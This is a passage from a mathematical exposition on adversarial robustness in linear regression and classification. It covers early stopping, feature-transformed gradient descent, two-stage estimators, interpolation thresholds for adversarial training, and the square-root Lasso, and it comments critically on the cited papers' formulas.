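1.1124 · max(1, condition number of Σ / c²)

of the lowest possible risk, where the condition number is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. The ℓ1 norm can never exceed √d times the ℓ2 norm, and it reaches this limit when all weights have the same absolute value, so c is at most 1. For a large number of independent Gaussian weights, c is about 0.80 (the paper has 1), and with Σ = I the factor is about 1.75. In the example with 10,000 small weights, c is only 0.11.

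Sparsity alone does not make shrinkage fail. Suppose Σ = I, s of the true weights equal 1 and the rest are zero. Then c = √(s/d), which can be tiny, and the bound is then useless. But the risk is convex and symmetric in the s nonzero coordinates, so some optimum has equal weights on those coordinates and zero elsewhere, which makes it a multiple of w0. Shrinkage fails when many small but nonzero weights accompany large ones.

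Dohmatob and Scetbon (2024), in *Precise Accuracy / Robustness Tradeoffs in Regression*, give a criterion that captures this difference and applies to any norm. They define

η = ‖Σw0‖ ‖w0‖∗ / ‖w0‖²_Σ

where the first factor uses the attack norm itself. This number is at least 1. They project an arbitrary model onto the line through w0, and show that the projection does not increase the model's error and multiplies its dual norm by at most η. They state the consequence only up to unspecified constants, but the same argument shows that the best multiple of w0 has at most 1.1124·η² times the lowest possible risk. For ℓ∞ attacks and Σ = I, η is the largest absolute weight times the sum of the absolute weights, divided by the sum of their squares. It equals 1 for s equal weights and about 10.9 in the example with 10,000 small ones. The bound is loose there, since it allows a factor of about 130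 and the actual ratio is about 27.

### Gradient descent on transformed features

If the path misses the robust optimum, one can change the path. Scetbon and Dohmatob propose a modified method, GD+, which works as follows.

1. Choose an invertible matrix M and replace every input x by Mx.
2. Run gradient descent from zero on the ordinary loss with the transformed inputs, and stop at time t with weights v.
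3. Convert back to weights on the original features. Since v·(Mx) = (Mᵀv)·x, these are w = Mᵀv.

In the original coordinates, the flow follows dw/dt = −MᵀMΣ(w − w0), so the weights at time t are

w(t) = (I − exp(−tMᵀMΣ))w0

If M is diagonal, this is the same as giving each feature its own learning rate, equal to the square of its entry in M. GD+ still ends at w0 and only changes the order in which it learns the weights.

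For a Mahalanobis attack, the right choice is M = B^(1/2). A change δ to the input becomes B^(1/2)δ in the transformed coordinates, which has Euclidean length √(δ·Bδ). The attack is therefore Euclidean in the new coordinates, where early stopping is known to work. Scetbon and Dohmatob extend their factor of 1.6862 to Mahalanobis attacks this way, and the same argument extends the sharper factor of 1.2147.

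In the first example, the path becomes (I − exp(−tB))w0. With m = 100, the weight on the safe second feature now grows at rate 100 and the weight on the exposed first feature at rate 0.01. At t = 1, the flow has learned almost all of the second weight and 1% of the first. Its risk is 0.0358, less than 1% above the optimum of 0.0356.

The stopping time t = 1 was not tuned. Dohmatob and Scetbon show that a time of order 1/r² is enough to come within a constant factor of the optimum, so knowing the attack takes the place of an oracle. Write a for the error ‖w − w0‖_Σ and b for r‖w‖∗. The adversarial risk a² + b² + 2c0ab lies between a² + b² and (1 + c0)(a² + b²), because 2ab never exceeds a² + b². For any attack norm, the model that minimises

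‖w − w0‖²_Σ + λ‖w‖∗²

with λ = r² is therefore within a factor 1 + c0 ≈ 1.80 of the optimum. For a Mahalanobis attack, this is a ridge model in the transformed coordinates. GD+ stopped at t = 1/λ has at most 1.2147 times the ridge model's value of this objective, by the inequality of Ali and colleagues.

Multiplying the two factors gives about 2.18, so stopping at exactly t = 1/r² keeps the risk within this factor of the optimum for any w0 and Σ. The same bound holds for ordinary gradient descent against a Euclidean attack, and independent label noise does not change it. The best stopping time has a tighter bound of 1.2147, but t = 1/r² needs no tuning.

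### What the transformation can do for other norms

For an arbitrary norm, there may be no transformation that makes the attack exactly Euclidean. Scetbon and Dohmatob measure the mismatch by κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest value of ‖(Mᵀ)⁻¹w‖₂/‖w‖∗ over all w. They prove that the risk of GD+, stopped at the best time, is within a factor of 1.6862·κ² of the optimum. When M = B^(1/2) and the attack is the matching Mahalanobis attack, κ is 1.

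They remark that minimising κ over M is hard in general. For ℓ∞ attacks, M = I gives the minimum, but it is too large to be useful. The ratio ‖w‖₂/‖w‖₁ then ranges from 1/√d to 1, so κ = √d and the bound is 1.6862·d. To see that no other M does better, let A = (Mᵀ)⁻¹ and let L be the largest value of ‖Aw‖₂/‖w‖₁. Each column of A has length at most L, so the average of ‖As‖₂² over all vectors s of plus and minus ones is at most dL². At least one such s therefore has ‖As‖₂ ≤ L√d. Since its ℓ1 norm is d, its ratio is at most L/√d, so κ is at least √d. With 10,000 features, the guarantee is at best a factor of about 17,000.

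Better guarantees must use information about w0. For uncorrelated features and any ℓp attack, Scetbon and Dohmatob prove that some choice of M and stopping time gets within a factor of 1.1124 of the optimum. They show that their near-optimal robust model shrinks each true weight, possibly to zero, without changing its sign. They choose a separate learning rate for each feature so that all weights reach their targets at the same time t. A weight that should reach 99% of its true value gets a rate of about 4.6/t, and one that should stay at zero gets a rate close to zero.

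The factor of 1.1124 is unnecessary here. If a weight lies outside the interval between zero and its true value, moving it to the nearer end cannot increase the error or the dual norm. The exact optimum therefore also shrinks each weight without changing its sign, and GD+ can come arbitrarily close to it. This agrees with the paper's two-feature experiment, in which the risk curves of GD+ and the optimum coincide.

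But the theorem does not provide a training method, because the learning rates are calculated from the robust optimum, which is the model that training is meant to find. In their experiment, the authors also find the optimum first, by grid search, and then construct M from it.

Unlike the other choices of M, M = Σ^(−1/2) requires no knowledge of w0. With it, GD+ learns every direction at the same speed and follows w(t) = (1 − e^(−t))w0 for any Σ, so the guarantee for uniform shrinkage applies. Scetbon and Dohmatob use this matrix in the text, but their Theorem 5.1 has M = Σ⁻¹. That choice would give (I − exp(−tΣ⁻¹))w0, which learns low-variance features first and does not rescale w0 uniformly. The printed matrix is evidently a slip, since the proof is about uniform rescaling.

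### Estimating first and shrinking afterwards

Scetbon and Dohmatob also propose an estimator that avoids the choice of a path. The first stage estimates w0 and Σ from the training data by any consistent method. The second stage inserts the estimates into

(‖w − w0‖_Σ + r‖w‖∗)²

and minimises over w. This extends Xing and colleagues' direct method, which minimises the exact risk, from Euclidean attacks to any norm.

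With a and b defined as before, this simpler objective is (a + b)², and the exact risk is a² + b² + 2c0ab. The simpler objective is never smaller, because c0 is below 1. The difference between them is 2(1 − c0)ab. Since 4ab is at most (a + b)², the difference is at most (1 − c0)/2 times (a + b)², which gives

(1 + c0)/2 · (a + b)² ≤ risk ≤ (a + b)²

The risk of the model that minimises (a + b)² is at most that model's value of (a + b)². This value is at most the optimal model's value of (a + b)², which is at most 2/(1 + c0) ≈ 1.1124 times the optimal model's risk. When w0 and Σ are known, the second stage therefore gives a risk at most about 11% above the minimum.

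The factor cannot be lowered. With Σ = I and a Euclidean attack of radius 1, every multiple of w0 between zero and w0 minimises (a + b)², and w0 itself has exactly 1.1124 times the lowest risk. The second stage could avoid this excess risk by minimising the exact risk directly, since the exact risk is convex.

For ℓ∞ attacks and uncorrelated features, the simpler objective has an almost explicit solution. Write s_j for the variance of feature j, and suppose the solution is neither zero nor w0. Setting the derivative of ‖w − w0‖_Σ + r‖w‖₁ to zero for a nonzero weight gives

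w_j = w0_j − (rτ/s_j)·sign(w0_j), where τ = ‖w − w0‖_Σ

and w_j = 0 whenever |w0_j| is at most rτ/s_j. This operation is called soft-thresholding. It removes small weights entirely and shrinks the others by an amount that is larger for low-variance features. In the example with 10,000 small weights, τ is about 0.1 and the threshold is about 0.01. The small weights vanish, the large one falls to 0.99 and the risk is about 0.0358.

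Because τ depends on the solution, Scetbon and Dohmatob search over a grid of values and keep the one with the lowest risk on held-out data. Their grid runs from 0 to the largest |w0_j|s_j, but it should run to that value divided by r, where all weights become zero.

The difference can be large when r is small. Suppose Σ = I, all 10,000 true weights equal 0.01 and r = 0.1. The zero model minimises the objective and has a risk of 1. The printed grid ends at τ = 0.01, where every weight is still 90% of its true value and the risk is about 82.

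For correlated features or other norms, a standard primal-dual algorithm minimises the sum of the two norms. It needs only a projection onto the Euclidean ball and a shrinkage step suited to the dual norm.

With limited data, their consistency theorem bounds the estimator's risk by 1.1124 times the optimum plus the sum of the squared errors in estimating w0 and Σ. The proof, however, bounds ‖w − w0‖_Σ + r‖w‖∗ only up to an additive term linear in the errors, and squaring that bound leaves a linear term whenever the optimal risk is positive. The estimator is still consistent up to the factor of 1.1124, but the proven rate is slower than the stated one. If the errors fall like 1/√n, quadrupling the data halves the extra term in the proven bound, rather than reducing it to a quarter as in the stated bound.

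### Both repairs need the attack norm

Adversarial training, GD+ and the two-stage estimator all require knowing the attack norm. GD+ uses it to choose M, and the two-stage estimator uses it in the second stage. Ordinary gradient descent can be run without knowing the norm, but its guarantee covers only Euclidean attacks, so anyone who stops it early for robustness is in effect assuming that attacks will be Euclidean.

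The methods differ in how much work must be repeated when the assumed attack changes. For a Mahalanobis attack, one run of GD+ is enough for every radius, because the radius affects only the stopping time. The first stage of the two-stage estimator uses neither the norm nor the radius, so a new attack requires repeating only the minimisation, with the same estimates. Adversarial training requires solving the whole optimisation problem again.

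### When robustness costs standard accuracy

The robust models in both counterexamples leave about 1% of the answer's variance unexplained and avoid most of the damage from the attack. Dohmatob and Scetbon ask how much accuracy a robust model must lose in general. They call a model ε-accurate if ‖w − w0‖_Σ is at most ε‖w0‖_Σ, so it leaves at most a fraction ε² of the answer's variance unexplained. They measure risk against noisy labels, so every risk includes the noise variance σ².

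The answer uses the penalised models introduced above, which minimise ‖w − w0‖²_Σ + λ‖w‖∗². The model with λ = r² is within a constant factor of the most robust one, and its relative error ‖w − w0‖_Σ/‖w0‖_Σ is called the free-lunch threshold. If ε is at or above this threshold, some ε-accurate model is as robust as any model can be, up to that constant. If ε is below it, lowering λ until the relative error is exactly ε gives a nearly optimal model. This model is nearly optimal because, for λ up to r², no model that is at least as accurate as the penalised one has a lower value of ‖w − w0‖²_Σ + r²‖w‖∗².

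An ε below the threshold does not prove that there is a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. With Σ = I and a Euclidean attack of radius 0.5, the threshold is 0.2, or 4% of the variance. But when predictions are compared with the noise-free answer, w0 is exactly optimal at this radius, so perfect accuracy requires no loss of robustness. Since the theorem ignores constant factors, it identifies a real trade-off only when the two risks differ by a large factor.

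Dohmatob and Scetbon give an example of such a large difference for ℓ∞ attacks, with Σ = I and true weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/d. The ℓ1 norm of w0 grows like log d, while its ℓ2 norm stays bounded. At an attack radius of 1/log d and with vanishing label noise, the risk of w0 stays above a fixed positive level as d grows, while the lowest possible risk slowly tends to zero. With 10,000 features and no label noise, the radius is about 0.109 and w0 has a risk of about 1.13. Keeping only the first 20 weights leaves 3% of the variance unexplained but lowers the risk to about 0.34. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor barely helps, since the best multiple of w0 also has a risk of about 1.13.

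For Euclidean attacks, the k-th variance is assumed to fall like k^(−β), with β above 1, and the k-th squared true weight like k^(−δ). If δ exceeds 1, ‖w0‖₂ stays bounded as features are added, and w0 is within a constant factor of the optimum for small attacks. If δ is 1 or less, ‖w0‖₂ grows without limit and very accurate models become fragile.

The earlier example with 10,000 features, variances 1/k² and all true weights equal to 1 has β = 2 and δ = 0. At r = 0.01, the most robust model leaves about 0.5% of the answer's variance unexplained and has a risk of about 0.028. If the model must leave no more than 0.01% unexplained, the lowest possible risk is about 0.25, almost nine times as high. These figures are calculated from the risk formula and do not appear in the paper.

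Dohmatob and Scetbon also apply this case to kernel regression, a linear method on nonlinear features of the input. From published measurements, they estimate δ at about 0.04 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 0.16 for FashionMNIST (clothing images). Both values are well below 1, which would make a trade-off unavoidable. They describe the calculation as rough, and it treats the kernel features as Gaussian.

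The sparse example is less informative. Each feature has variance 1/d, s of the true weights equal 1, and the rest are zero. The radius is set so that the attacker can shift the prediction of w0 by about 1. When s is small relative to d, the lowest risk tends to zero while accurate models keep a risk of order 1. But the variance of the answer is only s/d, so the risk of the zero model also tends to zero. Robustness reduces accuracy here only because the attack is far larger than the quantity being predicted, which makes predicting zero nearly optimal.

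## What adversarial training computes on a fixed regression data set

With unlimited data and noisy labels, adversarial training shrinks the weights at every positive radius. On a fixed data set with more features than points, it can instead fit every training point exactly over a range of radii. For Euclidean attacks with radii in that range, it returns the same model as ordinary gradient descent run to convergence.

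Let X be the matrix whose rows are the n training inputs, and let y be the vector of responses. Adversarial training minimises the average of (|y_i − x_i·w| + r‖w‖∗)² over the training points. Suppose d > n and the rows of X are linearly independent, so that interpolators exist. Let ŵ be the interpolator with the smallest dual norm.

### Exact fit up to a threshold radius

An exact fit can remain optimal at a positive radius because the loss contains the absolute residual. Moving from ŵ to weights that leave a small error ε on point i raises the average loss by about 2r‖ŵ‖∗ε/n, through the cross term in the square. If α_i is the rate at which ‖ŵ‖∗ grows with the response y_i, the move can also reduce the norm by |α_i|ε, which lowers the loss by about 2r²‖ŵ‖∗|α_i|ε. The total loss therefore falls only if r|α_i| is greater than 1/n. Under ridge regression, the same error adds only ε²/n to the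 loss, so a small enough error always lowers the objective, and ridge never interpolates at a positive penalty.

The rates α_i solve a second optimisation problem, the dual of the search for ŵ: maximise α·y subject to ‖Xᵀα‖ ≤ 1, where the norm is the attack norm. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that ŵ minimises the adversarial training loss exactly when r is positive and at most

r̄ = 1 / (n‖α‖∞)

where ‖α‖∞ is the largest absolute entry of the solution. Their proof uses subgradients, which generalise the gradient to functions with kinks. A convex function has its minimum at a point exactly when zero is one of its subgradients there.

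1. At ŵ every residual is zero, and the absolute value has every slope between −1 and 1 at zero. The subgradients of the training loss are therefore 2r‖ŵ‖∗(Xᵀρ/n + rg), where each ρ_i lies between −1 and 1 and g is a subgradient of the dual norm at ŵ.
2. By duality, Xᵀα is one such g. With this choice the bracket becomes Xᵀ(ρ/n + rα), which is zero if ρ = −nrα.
3. This ρ is allowed if nr‖α‖∞ ≤ 1, so ŵ is optimal up to r̄.
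4. Above r̄, a zero subgradient would require g = −Xᵀρ/(nr). Then −ρ/(nr) would also solve the dual problem, but its entries would all be smaller than ‖α‖∞, which contradicts the uniqueness of α.

If the dual problem has several solutions, the threshold comes from the one with the smallest ‖α‖∞. The claim in the published proof that every subgradient of the norm has the form Xᵀα is false for the ℓ1 norm, but steps 2 and 4 do not depend on it.

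For ℓ∞ attacks the dual problem is a linear programme. For ℓ2 attacks it has an explicit solution, and the threshold becomes

r̄ = ‖ŵ‖₂ / (n‖(XXᵀ)⁻¹y‖∞)

An earlier preprint, *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022), contains the interpolation result, but with the smallest absolute value of the nonzero entries of X as a sufficient radius. The worked example below contradicts that formula.

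### Zero weights from a second threshold

At w = 0 the subgradients of the training loss are (2/n)(−Xᵀy + r‖y‖₁g), where g can be any vector of attack norm at most one. Zero is among them exactly when

r ≥ ‖Xᵀy‖ / ‖y‖₁

so from this radius upward adversarial training ignores the inputs. This result does not require more features than points. As n grows, the ratio approaches ‖Σw0‖ divided by the mean absolute response, which for Gaussian data is the radius at which the zero model becomes optimal against noisy labels.

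With a single training point, the two thresholds coincide at ‖x‖. An attacker with that radius can move the input to the origin, where every linear model predicts zero. At this radius, the solution jumps from fitting the point exactly to having all weights equal to zero.

With few points and many features, both thresholds can be much higher than with unlimited data. For example, with 60 points and 10,000 uncorrelated Gaussian features of variance 1, the rows of X are nearly orthogonal and have length about 100. For Euclidean attacks, the formulas then give thresholds of roughly 5 and 16, compared with 0.798 and 1.253 for unlimited noise-free data. Adversarial training at radius 2 would thus fit all 60 points exactly, although the zero model has the lowest possible risk against an attack of that size.

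### An example with two points

For the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) with responses 2 and 1, and Euclidean attacks, the minimum-norm interpolator is (2, 1, 0), with norm √5. The dual solution is (2, 1)/√5 ≈ (0.894, 0.447), so adversarial training fits the data exactly for attack radii up to 1/(2 × 0.894) ≈ 0.559. The weights are all zero once the radius reaches √5/3 ≈ 0.745. The formula in the 2022 preprint would guarantee an exact fit at every radius below 1.

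Gradient flow and ridge regression each shrink the two weights in the same proportion, because the inputs are orthogonal and have the same length. The table compares adversarial training with the point on the gradient-flow path that has the lowest worst-case training loss.

| Radius r | Adversarial training | Its worst-case training loss | Best stopped gradient flow | Its worst-case training loss |
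|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | (2, 1, 0) | 1.250 | (2, 1, 0), never stop | 1.250 |
| 0.60 | (1.85, 1, 0) | 1.793 | (2, 1, 0), never stop | 1.800 |
| 0.65 | (1.67, 1, 0) | 2.073 | (2, 1, 0), never stop | 2.113 |
| 0.70 | (1.50, 1, 0) | 2.349 | (1.20, 0.60, 0) | 2.409 |
| 0.73 | (0.53, 0.31, 0) | 2.488 | (0.39, 0.19, 0) | 2.490 |
| 0.75 | (0, 0, 0) | 2.500 | (0, 0, 0) | 2.500 |

Adversarial training underfits the larger response first, because that response requires the most norm per unit. It keeps fitting the smaller one exactly until r ≈ 0.72, after which both weights fall to zero within a narrow range of radii. No ridge penalty or stopping time produces a model like (1.67, 1, 0). The difference in training loss is small, at most about 3% at the radii in the table.

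### The same end point as gradient descent, or a different one

For Euclidean attacks, ŵ is the minimum-ℓ2-norm interpolator, to which gradient descent from zero converges. Up to r̄, adversarial training therefore gives the same model as gradient descent run to convergence. Early stopping gives a different model, with smaller weights and nonzero training errors. If never stopping is one of the options, tuning the stopping time on held-out data cannot do worse on those data than adversarial training, because the adversarially trained model is one of the candidates.

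For ℓ∞ attacks, adversarial training at small radii returns the minimum-ℓ1-norm interpolator, which plain gradient descent generally does not reach. In the earlier example of a single training point with features (2, 1) and label 5, ℓ∞ training gives (2.5, 0) at every radius below 2, while gradient descent gives (2, 1). Early stopping cannot reach (2.5, 0) either, because every model on the gradient descent path is a multiple of (2, 1).

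Transforming the features changes which interpolator gradient descent converges to. With M = B^(1/2), the choice that suits a Mahalanobis attack, it converges to the interpolator with the smallest √(w·B⁻¹w). This is the dual norm for the attack, so the result again agrees with adversarial training at small radii. No fixed M gives this agreement for ℓ∞ attacks on every data set, because the ℓ1 norm is not a Euclidean norm in any coordinates.

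Ribeiro and colleagues also use the threshold r̄ to bound how much an attack of radius r_test can hurt ŵ on new data. The square root of the adversarial risk exceeds the square root of the standard risk by at most r_test/r̄ times the square root of the worst-case training loss at r̄. For an interpolator, that loss is r̄²‖ŵ‖∗², so r̄ cancels and the bound is r_test‖ŵ‖∗. For a given r_test, the bound therefore depends only on the norm of ŵ, and a larger threshold does not by itself tighten it. The harm that interpolation does under attack has to be assessed on new data.

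### When the solution is a ridge or Lasso model

Outside the interpolation range, adversarial training often looks like a familiar penalty. Let s_i be the sign of the residual at point i for the adversarially trained model, and suppose that no residual is zero. Near this model, the average absolute residual equals

s·y/n − (Xᵀs)·w/n

If Xᵀs = 0, the second term vanishes and the average absolute residual is locally constant. Ribeiro and colleagues show that the model then also minimises

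(1/n)‖y − Xw‖₂² + (r‖w‖∗ + s·y/n)²

The penalty depends on w only through its dual norm, so the solution is a ridge model for ℓ2 attacks and a Lasso model for ℓ∞ attacks. The equivalent penalty weight depends on the solution, and for the Lasso it is λ = 2r(A + r‖w‖₁), where A is the average absolute residual. The condition Xᵀs = 0 cannot hold when the rows of X are linearly independent, so it fails in the usual case of more features than points.

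One can check a narrow special case in advance. If all responses are positive, every feature has mean zero and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its response, then every s_i is 1 and Xᵀs = 0 exactly. Without an intercept, such a model fits badly because its predictions average zero while the responses are all positive. Centring the responses, as is usual, rules this case out because they are then no longer all positive.

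For more general data, the paper argues that Xᵀs/n tends to zero as n grows if the features have mean zero and a symmetric distribution. This argument treats the signs as independent of the features, but once the weights are shrunk, the residual contains part of the signal, so its signs depend on the features. For example, with unlimited data, Σ = I, ‖w0‖ = 1, r = 1 and no label noise, adversarial training gives 0.5w0. The sign of the residual is then the sign of y, so s·y/n tends to 0.798, and the penalised objective above has its minimum at about 0.10w0.

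For Gaussian features, the equivalence with ridge and Lasso still holds in the limit, because the adversarial risk depends only on the standard risk and the dual norm of the weights, and increases with both. The best model therefore has the lowest standard risk for its norm, which makes it a ridge model for ℓ2 attacks and a Lasso model for ℓ∞ attacks. Only the size of the penalty differs from the paper's formula. When label noise dominates the residuals, their signs are almost independent of the features and the formula is nearly right.

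A regularisation path traces the weights as the penalty or adversarial radius changes. On diabetes data with many more patients than features, the path for ℓ∞ adversarial training is almost indistinguishable from the Lasso path. The ℓ2 path resembles the ridge path, except that adversarial training sets all weights to zero at a finite radius, whereas ridge regression only shrinks them towards zero.

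With more features than points, the paths also differ at small penalties and radii. Ridge and the Lasso approach interpolation gradually as the penalty vanishes. By contrast, in simulations with 60 points and 200 uncorrelated Gaussian features, Ribeiro and colleagues find that the training error of adversarial training drops abruptly to zero at the radius that the formula for r̄ predicts. In the two-point example, the weights change continuously at r̄, so the transition is a kink rather than a jump.

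### Square-root Lasso and the noise level

The Lasso is hard to tune in practice because the right penalty is proportional to the standard deviation of the label noise, which is usually unknown. The square-root Lasso avoids this problem by minimising the root of the mean squared error plus λ‖w‖₁. Ribeiro and colleagues connect it to adversarial training through robust regression, which chooses w to minimise the largest value of ‖y − (X + Δ)w‖₂ over all allowed changes Δ to the data matrix X. Limiting each row of Δ, and so the change to each training example, gives adversarial training. Limiting the Euclidean length of each column, and so the total change to each feature across all examples, gives the square-root Lasso.

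When λ = r, the square of the square-root Lasso loss is very close to the adversarial training loss. Squaring does not change the minimiser, and expanding the square gives the adversarial training loss, except that the cross term contains the root mean squared residual instead of the mean absolute residual. For Gaussian residuals, the mean absolute residual is 0.798 times the root mean squared residual. The squared loss is also the sample version of the objective (‖w − w0‖_Σ + r‖w‖₁)² from the two-stage estimator for ℓ∞ attacks.

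The zero threshold explains why both methods can be tuned without knowing the noise level. Suppose the responses are pure noise ε. A good method should then return zero weights, and ℓ∞ adversarial training does so when r is at least ‖Xᵀε‖∞/‖ε‖₁. Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the required radius does not change. The Lasso needs a penalty proportional to ‖Xᵀε‖∞/n, which doubles with the noise.

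When there is also a signal, the theorem requires r to be more than three times this ratio. The mean squared error of the predictions at the training inputs, compared with the noise-free answers, is then at most

8r‖w0‖₁(‖ε‖₁/n + 10r‖w0‖₁)

For Gaussian noise and bounded features, a radius proportional to √(log d / n) satisfies the condition with high probability. The guaranteed bound then shrinks at the rate σ√(log d / n), the same rate as for a Lasso tuned with knowledge of σ.

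Once n is large enough, this radius lies above the interpolation threshold r̄, so the radii that give good statistical accuracy do not give an exact fit. An interpolator reproduces the label noise, so its error at the training inputs equals the noise variance, however large n is. If the radius in the theorem were below r̄, the bound would apply to the interpolator, and its error would have to tend to zero as n grows.

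The factor of three is far too cautious in practice. On wheat data, the 2023 paper multiplied the simulated ratio by 0.5, a value chosen by trial. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) replaced this with a cleaner rule, which simulates many vectors of Gaussian noise, computes ‖Xᵀε‖∞/‖ε‖₁ for each and takes the 95th percentile as the radius. Training then returns zero weights for 95% of pure-noise responses. For 500 points and 10,000 uncorrelated standardised features, this gives a radius of about 0.26 standard deviations. On the full wheat data (504 wheat lines), the rule reached an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.35, compared with 0.38 for a cross-validated Lasso, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely.

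*High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression* (Xie and Huo, 2024) proves a faster rate under stronger assumptions. It assumes that only s of the true weights are nonzero and that no sparse combination of features nearly vanishes on the training inputs (the restricted eigenvalue condition). With a radius of about 5.46√(log d / n), which again does not depend on σ, the prediction error is of order s log d / n. No method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor.

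The bound, however, is proportional to the larger of two terms, one that grows with the noise and one equal to 164‖w0‖₂², so it stops improving once the noise is small. With ten nonzero weights and uncorrelated features, the guaranteed error falls below that of the zero model only with several million training points, so the result is useful for its rate. The prescribed radius is also nearly three times the simulated one in the example with 500 points.

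All these radii are chosen for accuracy on unchanged inputs, and they shrink as n grows. A defender who knows the attack radius would normally train with a radius close to it instead, which also does not require knowing σ.

### Is there a stopping rule that does not need the noise level?

With unlimited data, stopping at t = 1/r² is such a rule for Euclidean attacks, because gradient descent then has no noise to fit.

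With limited data, a fixed stopping time does not adapt in this way. The gradient-flow path is linear in y, so changing the units of the responses only rescales the weights. But if the noise grows and the signal does not, the same stopping time fits more noise. Results for ridge regression give an idea of how much this matters. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) compares adversarial training with ridge regression for kernel methods, which are linear in nonlinear features of the input. Here R denotes the norm of the true function (‖w0‖₂ for a linear model), and we assume that the feature vectors have length 1.

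The paper's best ridge penalty is proportional to (σ/R)/√n and gives an error bound of 8σR/√n. Setting λ = 1/√n, which doesn't require knowing σ/R, gives a bound of 2(R + σ)²/√n. This is 3 times larger when σ/R is 0.1 and about 25 times larger when it is 0.01. The paper does not discuss early stopping, but a stopping time chosen without σ/R probably has a similar weakness, because ridge at penalty λ resembles gradient flow at t = 1/λ.

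Adversarial training with radius 1/√n has a bound of 32σR/√n + 16R²/n. The radius can be set without knowing σ, but the bound has the right dependence on σ only once n exceeds (R/2σ)², which is 2,500 when σ/R is 0.01. For smaller n, the second term dominates.

A stopping rule could adapt by estimating the noise from the residuals. The classical discrepancy principle stops when the mean squared residual has fallen to the noise variance, so it needs σ. One could instead stop when the residuals e = y − Xw satisfy

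‖Xᵀe‖ / ‖e‖₁ ≤ r

with r simulated from pure noise as above. At the start of training the left side equals the zero threshold, so this rule would return zero weights for exactly the same data as adversarial training. With more points than features the ratio falls to zero as gradient descent approaches the least-squares solution, and the rule stops somewhere on the way. With more features than points it can fail. In the two-point example the ratio stays at 0.745 throughout training, so the rule stops either immediately or never. I know of no guarantee for it even in the easier case. Held-out data also remove the need for σ, at the price of fewer training points.

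### Solving the training problem

Ordinary gradient descent handles the adversarial training loss poorly because of its kinks. For regression, Ribeiro and colleagues turn the problem into a sequence of ridge regressions, using the identity

(a + b)² = min over 0 < η < 1 of a²/η + b²/(1 − η)

which holds for positive a and b and has its minimum at η = a/(a + b). For Euclidean attacks, take a = |e_i| and b = r‖w‖₂ at each training point, and repeat two steps:

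1. With the η_i fixed, the loss is a ridge objective with weight 1/η_i on point i. Solve it for w.
2. With w fixed, set η_i = |e_i| / (|e_i| + r‖w‖₂).

A point with a small residual gets a very large weight in the next round, which is how the algorithm reaches exact fits. A tiny constant prevents division by zero. For ℓ∞ attacks, the same identity splits the ℓ1 norm into its coordinates and gives each feature its own penalty. On the wheat data, this solver converged in under five minutes, while a general-purpose convex solver had not finished after a day.

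For classification, the same paper replaces r‖w‖∗ in the logistic loss with an extra variable that must be at least as large. This makes the objective smooth, and gradient descent with a projection after each step then has an error of order 1/k after k steps, compared with 1/√k for descent directly on the original non-smooth loss.

When there are more features than points, choosing a training radius requires running the solver only for radii between the two thresholds. Every radius up to r̄ gives the same interpolator, and every radius above the second threshold sets every coefficient to zero.

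The kernel version uses the same algorithm. Ribeiro and colleagues let the attacker change the feature vector directly, by at most r in the norm of the feature space. The worst-case loss is again (|y − f(x)| + r‖f‖)², where f is the fitted function and ‖f‖ its norm. This is an upper bound on the loss from any change to the original input that moves the features by no more than r. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖₂²), these are the changes of Euclidean length at most √(log(2/(2 − r²))/γ). The paper prints r in place of r², which overstates the protection. With γ = 1 and r = 0.1, the guarantee covers changes of length up to 0.071, while the printed formula gives 0.226.

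## Where gradient descent ends in classification, with and without adversarial training

Early stopping protects a regression model partly by keeping its weights small, but small weights alone do not protect a classifier. Doubling the weight vector w doubles the largest shift an attacker can cause in a score, but it also doubles every score, so the same attacks succeed. A defence can therefore lower the error rate under attack only by changing the direction of w.

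The limit theorems apply to separable data, meaning data that some linear model classifies perfectly. Data are usually separable when there are more features than training points. On such data, the weights grow without bound under the logistic loss or the exponential loss e^(−s) of a signed score s, so the theorems describe only the direction of the weights.

### The two limits

For weights of unit ℓ2 norm, the margin is the smallest signed score over the training points. If the model classifies every point correctly, the margin is the Euclidean distance from the decision boundary to the nearest point. Soudry and colleagues (2018) proved that gradient descent on clean data converges in direction to the separator with the largest margin, which is the classical support vector machine.

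Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, proved the counterpart for adversarial training. The attack lowers every signed score by r‖w‖∗, so the robust margin of unit-norm weights is

min over i of y_i(x_i·w) − r‖w‖∗

Adversarial training by gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest robust margin. This is also the direction of the weight vector with the smallest ℓ2 norm that gives every perturbed point a signed score of at least 1.

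The theorem requires r to be below r_max, the largest radius at which some linear model still classifies every perturbed point correctly. Li and colleagues show that above r_max the adversarial loss has a finite minimiser, which also minimises the clean loss plus a penalty λ‖w‖∗. For the exponential loss, λ equals rL(w) at the solution, where L is the average clean loss. The paper doesn't give this value, but it follows from setting a subgradient of the logarithm of the adversarial loss, e^(r‖w‖∗)L(w), to zero. As in regression, the penalty depends on how well the model fits.

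The weights are all zero once r reaches a still larger value, ‖(1/n)Σ y_i x_i‖ in the attack norm. This follows from the subgradients at w = 0. Classification thus has the same three ranges of radii as regression with more features than points, except that in the lowest range the solution can now change with r.

### A mixture of two norms

Li and colleagues also rewrite the limit as the solution of a problem without perturbed points, in which the weights minimise

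‖w‖₂ + η‖w‖∗ subject to y_i(x_i·w) ≥ 1 for every i

for some positive η. A short argument gives the value of η. Let m(w) be the smallest signed score and γ the largest robust margin. Every w satisfies m(w) − r‖w‖∗ ≤ γ‖w‖₂, and equality holds for the limit direction. Any w with m(w) ≥ 1 therefore has γ‖w‖₂ + r‖w‖∗ ≥ 1, and the limit direction, scaled so that m(w) = 1, attains this bound. Dividing by γ shows that η = r/γ.

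The ℓ2 norm comes from gradient descent, and the dual norm comes from the attack. As r rises from zero to r_max, γ falls to zero and η grows from zero to infinity. Near r_max, the attack alone determines the solution.

### Why the limits coincide for Euclidean attacks

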